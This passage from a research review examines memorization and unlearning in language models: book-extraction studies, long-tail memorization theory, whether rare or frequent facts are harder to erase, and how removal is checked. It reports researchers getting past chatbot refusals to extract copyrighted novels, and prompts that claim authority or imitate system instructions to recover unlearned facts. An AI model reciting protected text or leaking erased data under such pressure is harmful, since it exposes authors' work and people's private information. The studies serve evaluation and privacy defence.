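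Famous facts also appear in many different wordings, and that has a larger effect. Wei and colleagues trained extra models on biographies that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded, so a person with 16 entries had 16 different texts instead of 16 identical ones. When the attacker knew everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 89 per cent of cases after training on paraphrases, compared with 100 per cent after training on exact copies. When the attacker knew only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high numbers of copies. Exact repetition had tied the facts more closely to one piece of text, while varied wording helped the model use them to answer new questions. With exam questions, however, models that had seen only paraphrases answered the original versions no better than chance.

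In a related fine-tuning study, *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles. They then mixed these texts with ordinary web text so that the invented texts made up 5% of the mix. Models learned to answer questions about the events best from the varied documents and least well from plain lists of the facts, even though the lists were shorter and so were repeated more often. The researchers conclude that a model may memorize wording and facts under different conditions. They caution that some of the improvement could come from learning what this kind of invented story is usually like rather than from learning the individual facts.

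A private record copied between two websites is closer to Hubble's exact copies, while a celebrity's birthplace is closer to its paraphrases. A method that stops a model from reciting one passage may be enough to remove the private record but barely affect the model's knowledge of the birthplace.

### Which books come out

Books provide vivid evidence of memorization, though nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how many copies of each book were in the training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. All 200 came from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its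 Llama models.

The procedure moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each position, it takes a stretch of 100 tokens and calculates the probability that the model, given the first 50, will produce the next 50 exactly. A stretch counts as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1 per cent. The probability is a product of 50 separate token probabilities, so even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would score only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. On books published after a model's training, the method found nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

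The table gives the share of each book's characters that fell within at least one stretch extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized the most overall.

| Book | Share extracted |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *1984* | nearly all |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |
| *M. Butterfly* | almost none |

Most of the 200 books were at the bottom of this range, with less than 2 per cent extracted. Across a random sample of Books3, the same model had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of stretches of text on average, even though it had memorized a few books almost entirely. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave the model just "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it produced the whole book nearly word for word with minor help at chapter breaks.

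Longer prompts changed some of these results. The extracted share of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80 per cent with 800. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt was too short, though scores for other books stayed low whatever the prompt.

Two details suggest that the number of copies matters more than whether a book was in the training data. The seven largest models, from several companies, all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that appear on many websites. Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, could reproduce widely shared quotations that also appeared in one of the test books. But the choice of book does not determine the result by itself. Pythia 12B also had Books3 in its training data, but at a stricter threshold of 1 per cent it yielded only 0.40 per cent of *Harry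 Potter*, hardly more than its 0.34 per cent of *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B yielded 90.9 per cent of *Harry Potter* at the same threshold. The two models differ in size and training, so a famous text can be in the training data without being memorized.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 older books from four chatbots in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Two chatbots complied directly, while the other two did so only after the researchers got around their refusals. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

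Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 per cent, Grok 3 70.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 4.0 per cent. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent. Grok reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* and GPT-4.1 none, though GPT-4.1's version had the right characters and plot. None of the four models could be made to start reproducing *The Duchess War*, a historical romance.

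Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these figures, because they used different settings for each system and usually report the most successful run. The figures are also minimums, since the researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. Their choice of books was not neutral either, because they mostly picked ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized.

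A recitation test before and after unlearning could show a large change for *Harry Potter*, but almost none for *Sandman Slim*.

### Why single examples can be worth memorizing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical reason why a model can lose accuracy by ignoring anything it sees only once.

His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to examples such as photographs. Each class contains many subgroups, such as different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common, but a long tail of others is rare, and some will appear exactly once in a training set of *n* examples. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of all data, similar pictures are likely to turn up later, and a classifier that has memorized the one label will do better on them. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorizing the label barely helps. A single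 example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the classifier can get the useful labels only by memorizing the useless ones too.

Feldman expresses the cost as a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples that the classifier gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in training. If α is an item's frequency, drawn from the distribution of possible frequencies, then

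τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E stands for the average over that distribution. Feldman works this out for 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 items, where the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples then appear once. Each one that the classifier fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error, five times what it would add if every such item were as rare as the rarest. Ignoring them all would raise the error rate by about 7 percentage points.

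This need not conflict with the finding that language models rarely recite text with few copies, because Feldman's classifier has to remember only one label, while Carlini and colleagues require a model to reproduce 50 tokens in exact order. His theorem also describes what a learner must do for the best accuracy on long-tailed data, and a language model that passes over most of its data only a few times may not reach that accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to more typical datasets.

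To connect the theory with language models, researchers need a measure that works without labels. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe one called counterfactual memorization:

mem(*x*) = E[M(*f*, *x*)] − E[M(*f*′, *x*)]

A text's memorization score is the average performance on it of models trained with the text, minus the average for models trained without it. Performance can be measured by, for example, the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly, and each average is over repeated training runs. Feldman and Zhang used this score for classifiers, and the version here extends it to text. Computing it directly can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large models. Hubble approximates the score for groups of texts with less computation, because it assigns the number of copies at random, which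 makes the texts with no copies a fair comparison for the rest.

Counterfactual memorization and extraction can rank the same texts in opposite orders. If the training data contains a thousand copies of a passage from *Harry Potter*, a model can recite it, but removing one copy changes almost nothing because 999 remain, so the counterfactual memorization of that copy is close to zero. A phone number that appears once is much harder to extract, but anything the model has learned about its digits depends on that one copy. Feldman also argues that some rare examples help a model with similar cases, so removing them can make it perform worse on those cases. A phone number is unlikely to be one of these examples, since its digits don't help predict anyone else's.

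## Whether frequent facts are harder to erase than rare ones

Frequent facts are plausibly harder to erase than rare ones, because a famous fact appears in thousands of training documents. If so, an unlearning method that works on the Harry Potter novels should also work on an obscure detail, and tests built on famous texts would be more informative than they seem.

Whether frequent facts are harder to erase than rare ones depends on what "harder" means. A method can erase almost any fact if it is allowed to destroy other knowledge too, so a fair comparison has to account for collateral damage, the loss of knowledge the model should have kept. The facts also need a similar origin, since a model may hold a fact from pretraining differently from one that researchers added just before the test. Experiments since 2025 mostly support the claim that frequent facts are harder to erase, but several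 don't separate the effect of frequency from that of damage or origin, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

### Biographies repeated ten times

Krishnan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch so that they could control how often each fact occurred. They generated biographies of 10,000 invented people, with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and 60,000 questions and answers about those details. A sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, and another sixth formed a low-count group. The models trained on every biography, but they saw questions and answers only for a separate half of the people, which taught them how to answer such questions. By the end of training, they scored about 80 per cent on questions about either group, so accuracy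 on the two groups was similar before unlearning began.

The researchers then unlearned one detail at a time, such as the employer, using only the questions and answers for one group. They tested the models by asking questions ("Which company did Natalie Schneider work for?") and by giving them the opening of a biography to complete. With gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the smallest model's score on the questions fell well below 20 per cent for both groups, but its score on completing biographies was still about 20 percentage points higher for high-count biographies than for low-count ones. A variant of NPO gave a similar pattern.

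The low-count facts were therefore easier to remove, as the premise predicts, but a test made up only of questions would have shown no difference. Much of the unlearning seems to have broken the link between a question and its answer while leaving the biography in place. This effect grew with model size, as larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but completed more of the biographies. Refusal training, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know", was an extreme case, with scores for completing biographies never falling below 98 per cent in either group.

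The models were trained on even the low-count biographies at least 100 times each, because training made 100 passes through the data. These biographies were therefore not rare in the way that a phone number on two web pages is rare. Each repetition of a high-count biography also used new sentence templates, so those people's details appeared in more varied wording as well as more often.

### Facts counted in real training data

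Krishnan and colleagues ran a more realistic test on OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They collected questions about capital cities, book authors, and other Wikipedia facts, and counted how often each subject and answer appeared close together in the data. They sorted each collection into thirds by count, unlearned facts from the top or bottom third, and used the middle third as the retain set.

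| Questions | Median count, low group | Median count, high group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Other Wikipedia facts | 226 | 185,913 |

For the same loss of general ability, the model usually kept more of its answers about frequent facts than about rare ones. In some runs it lost its answers about frequent facts but could still judge whether a question and answer were a true pair, with performance at 99 per cent or more. This is better evidence for the premise than the biographies give, since the facts come from ordinary pretraining and the comparison accounts for the loss of general ability.

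Here too, the "low" groups include facts that appear often. The low group of capitals includes Oranjestad, which appears near the name of its country, Aruba, about 44,000 times. The low group of books includes a Shakespeare play because the question used the title "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which appears near his name only 128 times. The model's training data must contain the same fact far more often under the title *Othello*. The results provide little evidence about a fact with one or two mentions.

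While looking for suitable settings, Krishnan and colleagues also found that unlearning ruined the model more often than it made the model forget effectively.

### Forgetting at equal damage

*The Silence of the Facts* compares popular and rare facts on a larger scale, using UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the questions, then tried to remove either the most or the least popular 10 per cent, about 1,160 facts. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with ROUGE, the measure of shared wording also used in TOFU.

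Gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts from 1.000 to 0.191 and the score on rare facts from 0.969 to 0.633. Much of the drop on popular facts came from general damage to the model, so these scores alone don't show that popular facts were easier to erase. The score on the retain set, which started at 0.989, fell to 0.409 when popular facts were the target and to 0.867 when rare facts were. In one example of this kind of damage, the model named the capital of France as "LaBaguette".

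The table below shows how far each method reduced the scores on the forget set and the retain set.

| Method | Popular facts: forget set | Popular facts: retain set | Rare facts: forget set | Rare facts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.809 | 0.580 | 0.336 | 0.122 |
| Gradient difference | 0.002 | none | 0.117 | 0.011 |
| NPO | 0.589 | 0.158 | 0.206 | 0.053 |
| RMU | 0.118 | 0.393 | 0.243 | 0.367 |

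Dividing the loss on the forget set by the loss on the retain set shows roughly how many points of targeted knowledge a method removes for each point of retained knowledge lost. For gradient ascent, the ratio was 2.8 for rare knowledge but only 1.4 for popular knowledge. RMU also removed about twice as much rare knowledge as popular knowledge for the same damage, though it damaged the model badly in both cases. With NPO, the two ratios were almost equal, at 3.9 and 3.7. Gradient difference removed some rare knowledge with little damage to retained knowledge, but it removed almost no popular knowledge.

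This favours the premise, but the ratio is a crude measure because damage does not grow in proportion to forgetting. Gradient ascent pushed popular facts much further than rare ones, and the last part of a large drop may do more damage than the first. A better test would vary the strength of unlearning and compare results at similar levels of damage.

In a partial comparison from the UNLamb experiments, popular facts were easier to remove than rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, on forget sets containing 15 per cent of the facts. At the lowest rate, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 0.999 to 0.499 and left a score of 0.842 on the retain set. No method did as well with rare facts at any of the three rates. Gradient difference came closest, but it left a higher score on the rare facts, 0.569, and a lower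 one on the retain set, 0.772.

Three learning rates are too few to settle the question, however. On rare facts, gradient ascent had almost no effect at the lowest rate (0.941 on the forget set and 0.985 on the retain set), but doubling that rate caused near-total collapse (0.021 and 0.038). A rate between these two may work better.

The results for Google's Gemma 7B need the same care. Gradient ascent barely lowered the score on popular facts, from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25. This supports the premise less clearly than it appears to, because unlearning the rare facts also reduced the retain-set score from 0.50 to 0.40, while unlearning the popular ones did not reduce it. A stronger setting might have removed more of the popular facts while doing only as much damage to the retain set as unlearning the rare ones did. Gradient difference gives a slightly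 fairer comparison. It reduced the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.32 with a retain-set loss of 0.03, and the score on popular facts from 0.91 to 0.89 with no retain-set loss.

Using the same settings throughout does not make such comparisons fair. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this for unlearning methods in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, a study of models that take both images and text. At one learning rate, RMU clearly beat a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. At a rate five times higher, RMU lost to it by a wide margin. Rare and popular facts may also need different settings, so a single shared setting can favour either group.

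### Facts the model had only just learned

Another problem with the UNLamb comparison is that the model learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.051 on the rarest 15 per cent of the facts and 0.536 on the most popular 15 per cent. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.973 and 0.999. Nearly all of the final score on rare facts therefore came from fine-tuning, compared with a little under half of the score on popular facts.

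Only part of the popular set fits Borisiuk and colleagues' description of the benchmark as a test of knowledge that a model acquired naturally. They mostly compared newly learned obscure facts with famous facts, some newly learned and some already known. If the rare facts were easier to erase, the reason could be that they were rare or that the model had learned them an hour earlier.

Even after fine-tuning, the smaller versions of Llama 3, with one and three billion parameters, scored only 0.160 and 0.211 on the rarest tenth of the facts, which left little to unlearn.

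The size of the forget set mattered as well. With the smallest set, 582 facts, gradient ascent reduced the rare score only from 0.967 to 0.905 and the popular score from 1.000 to 0.993, and NPO ended at the same values. With 1,750 facts, gradient ascent at the same learning rate reduced every score to zero, including those on the retain set. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that the middle size works best.

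That is awkward for privacy, since one person's deletion request might concern five facts rather than 582. But the experiment does not show that small size itself makes a set harder to unlearn. The researchers made two passes through each forget set, so a smaller set presumably also meant fewer training steps. A developer could make more passes through a short list, although three or more passes caused severe damage in the researchers' trials.

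### The same facts before and after fine-tuning

A second benchmark, DUET, separates the effect of popularity from that of origin. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, built it only from facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already state more or less correctly, about 28,600 in all, and ranked them by Wikipedia link counts. They then unlearned the same facts from the original model and from a copy they had fine-tuned on the whole collection. The main experiments used 482 popular and 482 rare facts about cities.

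These are the results for NPO, on the same kind of word-overlap score as before.

| Model and facts | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 → 0.428 | 0.990 → 0.944 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 → 0.364 | 0.990 → 0.849 |
| Pretrained, rare | 0.691 → 0.450 | 0.871 → 0.790 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.766 → 0.922 | 0.871 → 0.888 |

In the fine-tuned model, NPO removed about the same amount of popular and rare knowledge, but removing the popular facts also erased three times as much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. This is the kind of comparison needed to test the premise that frequent facts are harder to erase, and it supports that premise.

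In the pretrained model, gradient ascent raised the word-overlap score on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.918, almost the same rise as with NPO. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the model responded to unlearning as if it were more training on familiar material. However, accuracy as judged by another language model fell from 0.915 to 0.804. The replies may have come to resemble the reference answers in form while more of them were wrong.

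The pretrained results are much less one-sided when scored by the judge. With gradient ascent, the forget set lost about 1.3 points for each point lost on the retain set, whether the facts were popular or rare. Gradient difference did better on rare facts, at 2.5 points against 1.2 for popular ones. NPO did better on popular facts, at 7.6 points against 2.5 for rare ones. So by this measure, rare facts are not consistently easier to erase than popular ones when both come from pretraining.

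Results from self-distillation point more clearly towards frequent facts being harder to erase. This method trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, here with less weight on the content to be forgotten. At a middle learning rate, it reduced the pretrained model's word-overlap score on rare facts from 0.691 to 0.562, but its score on popular facts only from 0.766 to 0.753. The retain score did not fall in either case.

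Other parts of the same study go in both directions:

- **Gemma, fine-tuned.** NPO reduced rare facts from 0.973 to 0.298 but popular facts only from 0.994 to 0.961, with small changes on the retain set. This strongly supports the premise.
- **Gemma, pretrained.** Gradient ascent reduced popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032 and rare facts from 0.515 to 0.267. The damage was severe and roughly equal, so here popular facts were the easier ones.
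- **Llama, fine-tuned on mixed topics.** NPO left popular facts at 0.482 and rare facts at 0.668, with about 0.74 and 0.73 on the retain set. Rare facts were harder to remove.

The fine-tuning method also changed the outcome. In the main experiments, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they had instead fine-tuned all the parameters, gradient ascent reduced the score on popular city facts from 0.998 to 0.439 but left the score on rare ones at 0.991. They didn't report retain scores with these figures, so the score on popular facts may have fallen only because the whole model deteriorated.

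DUET's rare facts are also not very obscure, and a model may be able to guess some of them from the wording of the question. For example, the founder of Welch's was Thomas Bramwell Welch, and cowpunk is a kind of punk music. Keeping only questions that the model could answer may favour such facts. A reference model retrained without them might also answer these questions correctly.

### Why fine-tuned facts disappear faster

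In DUET, fine-tuned facts were easier to remove than pretrained ones in one important respect. Unlearning rare facts lowered scores on them further in the fine-tuned model and did less damage. Chew and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge directly. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of real people and landmarks that the models knew from pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, then unlearned each group with the same settings.

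Under NPO, performance on the invented items dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, because some hardly removed anything and others severely damaged the model.

Chew and colleagues explain the difference by comparing unlearning to running fine-tuning backwards. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. Subtracting Δ restores the original model, which removes the invented facts without damaging anything else. So a harmless solution exists, but gradient ascent or NPO may not find it. A developer who still had the original model could use it instead of unlearning.

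When a model learns a fact during pretraining, there is no earlier version of the finished model without that fact to return to. For this case, Chew and colleagues derive, under three assumptions, the minimum amount of other knowledge the model must lose when the fact is erased. Let γ be the amount by which the score on the unwanted knowledge must fall.

1. The score cannot change by more than K for each unit of distance that the parameters move. They must therefore move a distance of at least γ/K.
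2. The model is close to its best on the knowledge it should keep. Moving a short distance *d* can improve that score by at most ε₀*d*, where ε₀ is small.
3. Moving away also carries a penalty of at least μ*d*²/2, where μ measures how quickly the retained score drops off.

If ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K), putting the minimum distance into the difference between penalty and improvement gives

loss of retained knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

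When ε₀ is zero, doubling the required drop quadruples the minimum loss. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is strong. It requires every small change to the parameters to carry a penalty, so it assumes that the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept are closely connected.

Frequency does not appear in the formula, but it could affect γ. If a model knows a rare fact only weakly, its score is already close to the target and needs a smaller drop. Other things being equal, the minimum loss is then smaller. This gives the premise some theoretical support for pretrained facts, though the actual loss could still be larger than the minimum.

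Real landmarks might resist unlearning because they come from pretraining or because they are well known, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Its real landmarks include Berlin Cathedral, which many web pages describe, while its invented landmarks do not occur in pretraining. A little-known building that appears on two web pages would help to tell the explanations apart, but neither group was designed to include one.

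This matters because many unlearning tests use fine-tuned facts as stand-ins for private data. The details of TOFU's invented authors, for example, may be unusually easy to remove. Six of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed also rely on fine-tuned knowledge. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a method can erase a rare fact learned in pretraining, even though both kinds of fact are obscure.

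### Wording and shared passages

Famous facts are mentioned more often than rare ones, and they also appear in many different wordings and alongside many different facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wordings and the accompanying facts by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people.

To avoid choosing a single setting, they increase the strength of unlearning step by step and record how much the model still knows of the forget set and the retain set at each step. The area under the resulting curve summarises the trade-off. A value of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher values indicate more selective forgetting.

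Unlearning became less selective when each fact in the forget set had three paraphrases in training instead of one description, and more selective when the facts in the retain set had the paraphrases. Selectivity also improved when every fact had three paraphrases, so it depended partly on how well the model had learned the unwanted facts compared with the rest. Because three paraphrases are also three mentions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of varied wording from that of frequency.

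If the pattern holds for pretraining, unlearning should work better on a rare fact surrounded by well-established knowledge than on a famous fact surrounded by obscure knowledge. But this depends on what else the model has to keep. Removing one private person's details may do little harm to the model's knowledge of Paris but a great deal to its knowledge of another private person. Retain sets of fairly well-known facts would not reveal that harm.

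Facts were harder to remove when they shared a passage with other facts than when they were paraphrased. Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs that each combined several facts about a person, then tried to remove only some of those facts. In all but one of the main comparisons, the score was close to 0.5, meaning that the models lost the other facts at about the same rate as the unwanted ones. When each fact had its own text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. Removal also worked better when it targeted everything in a paragraph, or when the training paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence.

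A rare fact can easily be in this position. Someone's home address might appear only on a page that also describes their published work, and they may want to erase the address from the model but keep the work. A celebrity's birthplace appears in many contexts, which could make it easier to separate from any one of them. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so it is still unclear how strongly this affects facts learned in pretraining.

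### Typical and unusual examples

Earlier work on image classifiers seems to contradict the idea that frequent facts are harder to erase. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that for most methods, the examples a model had memorized most were the hardest to unlearn. They used Feldman's memorization score, which is highest for atypical examples, so unusual data was harder to unlearn in that study.

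The researchers picked 3,000 images with the lowest memorization scores, 3,000 with the highest and 3,000 from the middle, and unlearned each group separately. They judged the result against a retrained reference model:

score = (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *d*₃)

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and new images. The score is 1 when all three differences are zero.

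A model retrained without an ordinary picture of a horse still labels that picture "horse", because it has learned from other pictures. The original model gives the same answer, and Zhao and colleagues note that doing nothing may be acceptable. For a strange or mislabelled picture, the retrained model is usually wrong, so unlearning has to change the original model much more.

Two methods that train a model towards new, random labels showed the opposite pattern, doing well on unusual images but badly on ordinary ones, where they pushed accuracy below that of the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues used these differences to treat a mixed forget set in stages. On a standard collection of small photographs, they left the least memorized images alone, trained further on the retain set to remove the middle group, and relabelled the most memorized ones. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for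 the best single method applied to the whole set.

The conflict with Krishnan and colleagues comes largely from different definitions of success. They count a fact as unlearned when the model no longer gives the answer, which requires a big change if the fact has thousands of mentions. For the image classifiers, success means matching a model that never saw particular examples, which requires only a small change if thousands of similar examples remain. A famous fact can therefore be hard to erase as a whole, while any one document that mentions it is trivial to unlearn.

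A private phone number has few mentions in the training data, which should make it easier to erase. But its digits are arbitrary, so a model that has learned them differs sharply from one retrained without them. Results on obscure capitals cannot show which property matters more.

Zhao and colleagues also found that every method did worse when the classifier's internal representations of the forget set and the retain set overlapped more. The drop was largest for relabelling, perhaps because teaching the model a wrong label for one picture also changes its answers for similar pictures it should still recognise. This fits what Wu and colleagues later found for facts in shared passages.

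In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024), Barbulescu and Triantafillou studied passages of the Pile that GPT-Neo had memorized. They point out that a good average over the forget set can hide passages the model still remembers among others it has completely forgotten. If text from outside the training data has an average memorization score of 30 per cent, for example, they treat a passage that still scores above 60 per cent after unlearning as extractable. Forgetting a passage too thoroughly can also let someone with access to the model's parameters recover it. Barbulescu and Triantafillou therefore measure and adjust unlearning for each passage separately.

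The comparisons of frequent and rare facts report averages over roughly a hundred to several thousand facts or questions, so they could miss a few rare facts that resist removal. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) tries to predict how hard each item will be to erase by examining the model's circuits, the internal components that work together to produce an answer. The same unlearning algorithm performed differently on forget sets that the metric classed as easy and those it classed as hard, which suggests that the training data alone does not fully predict how hard a fact is to erase.

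### What success on famous facts predicts

The experiments give some reason to expect that a method that can remove a famous pretrained fact while preserving nearly all the model's other knowledge can also remove a typical rare one, provided that the developer adjusts the settings and allows a similar amount of damage. The best support comes from OLMo, where "rare" usually meant more than a hundred mentions. None of the experiments reports separate results for pretrained facts that occur only once or twice.

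The prediction is much weaker if the famous material came from fine-tuning, as in the MUSE version of the Harry Potter test. It is also weaker if the unlearning method succeeded only by damaging the model, or if the rare item is a string of arbitrary digits rather than an ordinary fact.

If famous facts are harder to erase, some methods that cannot remove Harry Potter may still be good enough for rare data. Gradient difference left almost all of Gemma's popular facts in place, but it cut the score on rare facts by nearly a third with little damage. A developer who tested methods only on famous texts would have rejected it.

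## How removal is checked, and why checks weaken on rare data

An unlearned model that fails to state a fact may have lost it, or the question may have failed to elicit it. To find out which, researchers ask the model harder questions, compare its probabilities with those of a retrained reference model, or use membership inference to look for traces of the training data. The last two checks are statistical and can detect knowledge that never appears in a reply. But they need many test items, and a phone number that appears on two web pages provides hardly any.

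### Questions under pressure

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change of wording can bring back answers that a model seems to have forgotten. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to remove two of them, who account for 40 questions. Besides NPO and RMU, they used SimNPO, which resembles NPO but doesn't compare the model with the original, and AltPO, which also trains the model towards a plausible alternative answer.

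Another language model then wrote new prompts and revised the ones that failed. Some prompts pressured the unlearned model by claiming authority or giving it a role. Others only changed the form of the question, for example into a multiple-choice item or a passage to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. The table shows their results alongside forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model resembles a retrained reference model.

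| Model | Forget quality | Replies judged to leak |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| "Unprotected base model" | not given | 87.5% |

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Microsoft Research's blog post on the study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that is hard to recover. The table doesn't measure that gap directly, because Gupta and colleagues scored the plain questions by forget quality and used the judge only on the altered ones. Both the questions and the measure therefore differ between the two sets of results.

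Pressure in the prompt may also matter less than the averages suggest. Plain requests for a full factual answer drew leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 to 90 per cent for prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions. Multiple-choice questions drew the fewest, between 45 and 70 per cent. In a separate study, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, indirect and reversed questions drew out more unwanted knowledge than adversarial ones.

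When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95 per cent of the replies counted as leaks. They scored these replies by word overlap with the reference answer instead of using the judge. A correct reply in Japanese would have scored close to zero against an English reference.

### What an ignorant model could guess

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their result with an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model still gave his birthplace as Kuwait City, Kuwait, matching the reference answer word for word. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", Kuwait City is the country's capital, and the rest of the sentence repeats the question. A model never trained on text about this author could easily give the same answer.

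Other replies reproduce sentences too long to be guesses. One model treated with NPO reproduced a 27-word sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his style, and a model treated with AltPO reproduced a long sentence about his themes. Unlearning clearly left some of the text in these models, but a few examples don't show how much.

To find out, researchers would have to put the same prompts to a model that never trained on the two authors. The best choice would be TOFU's retrained reference model, because it has learned about the other 198 authors and may have picked up what TOFU's authors tend to be like. Gupta and colleagues report no such control. Let *b* be the leak rate before unlearning, *u* the rate after it and *c* the rate for the model that never learned the facts. The share of the learned knowledge that the prompts can still reach is then roughly

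(*u* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*)

For NPO, *u* is 72.8 per cent, and *b* is 87.5 per cent if that figure comes from the fine-tuned model. The published figures are consistent with a control that appeared to leak in 10 per cent of cases, which would leave about 81 per cent of the knowledge recoverable, but also with one that appeared to leak in 70 per cent, which would leave only 16 per cent.

Even the value of *b* is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether their "unprotected base model" had been trained on TOFU, and elsewhere in the paper they use "base language model" for Meta's model before fine-tuning. The comparison makes more sense if the unprotected model was fine-tuned on TOFU. If it wasn't, 87.5 per cent is the score of a model that had no knowledge of TOFU's authors, and the rates for the unlearned models are no evidence of remaining knowledge.

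The judge also made errors. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its decision on seven. In one case, a model was asked about the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents, a florist and a game developer, and answered that they were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this reply 0.739 and counted it as a leak. It also counted a wrong genre as a leak, at 0.213, and missed a correct disclosure, at 0.190. Two of the seven replies it marked as leaks therefore revealed nothing. Ten hand-picked examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but a judge that gives high scores to wrong answers in the right sentence pattern would also give them to a model that lacks the information.

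The reported correlation between the judge's scores and ROUGE is strong, at 0.924 over 1,280 replies. This offers limited reassurance, because a shared sentence pattern also raises ROUGE scores.

The procedure came from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which reported much lower leak rates on TOFU with a smaller model, 400 questions and a different judge. The rates were 60 per cent for SimNPO, 36.25 for NPO, 30 for AltPO and 16.5 for RMU. RMU was the most resistant of the four methods in this study but the least resistant in Gupta and colleagues' study. In *REBEL*, the model that writes the prompts is also given the correct answer, so its prompts might contain hints. A control on the same prompts would expose this as well.

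### Many replies to one question

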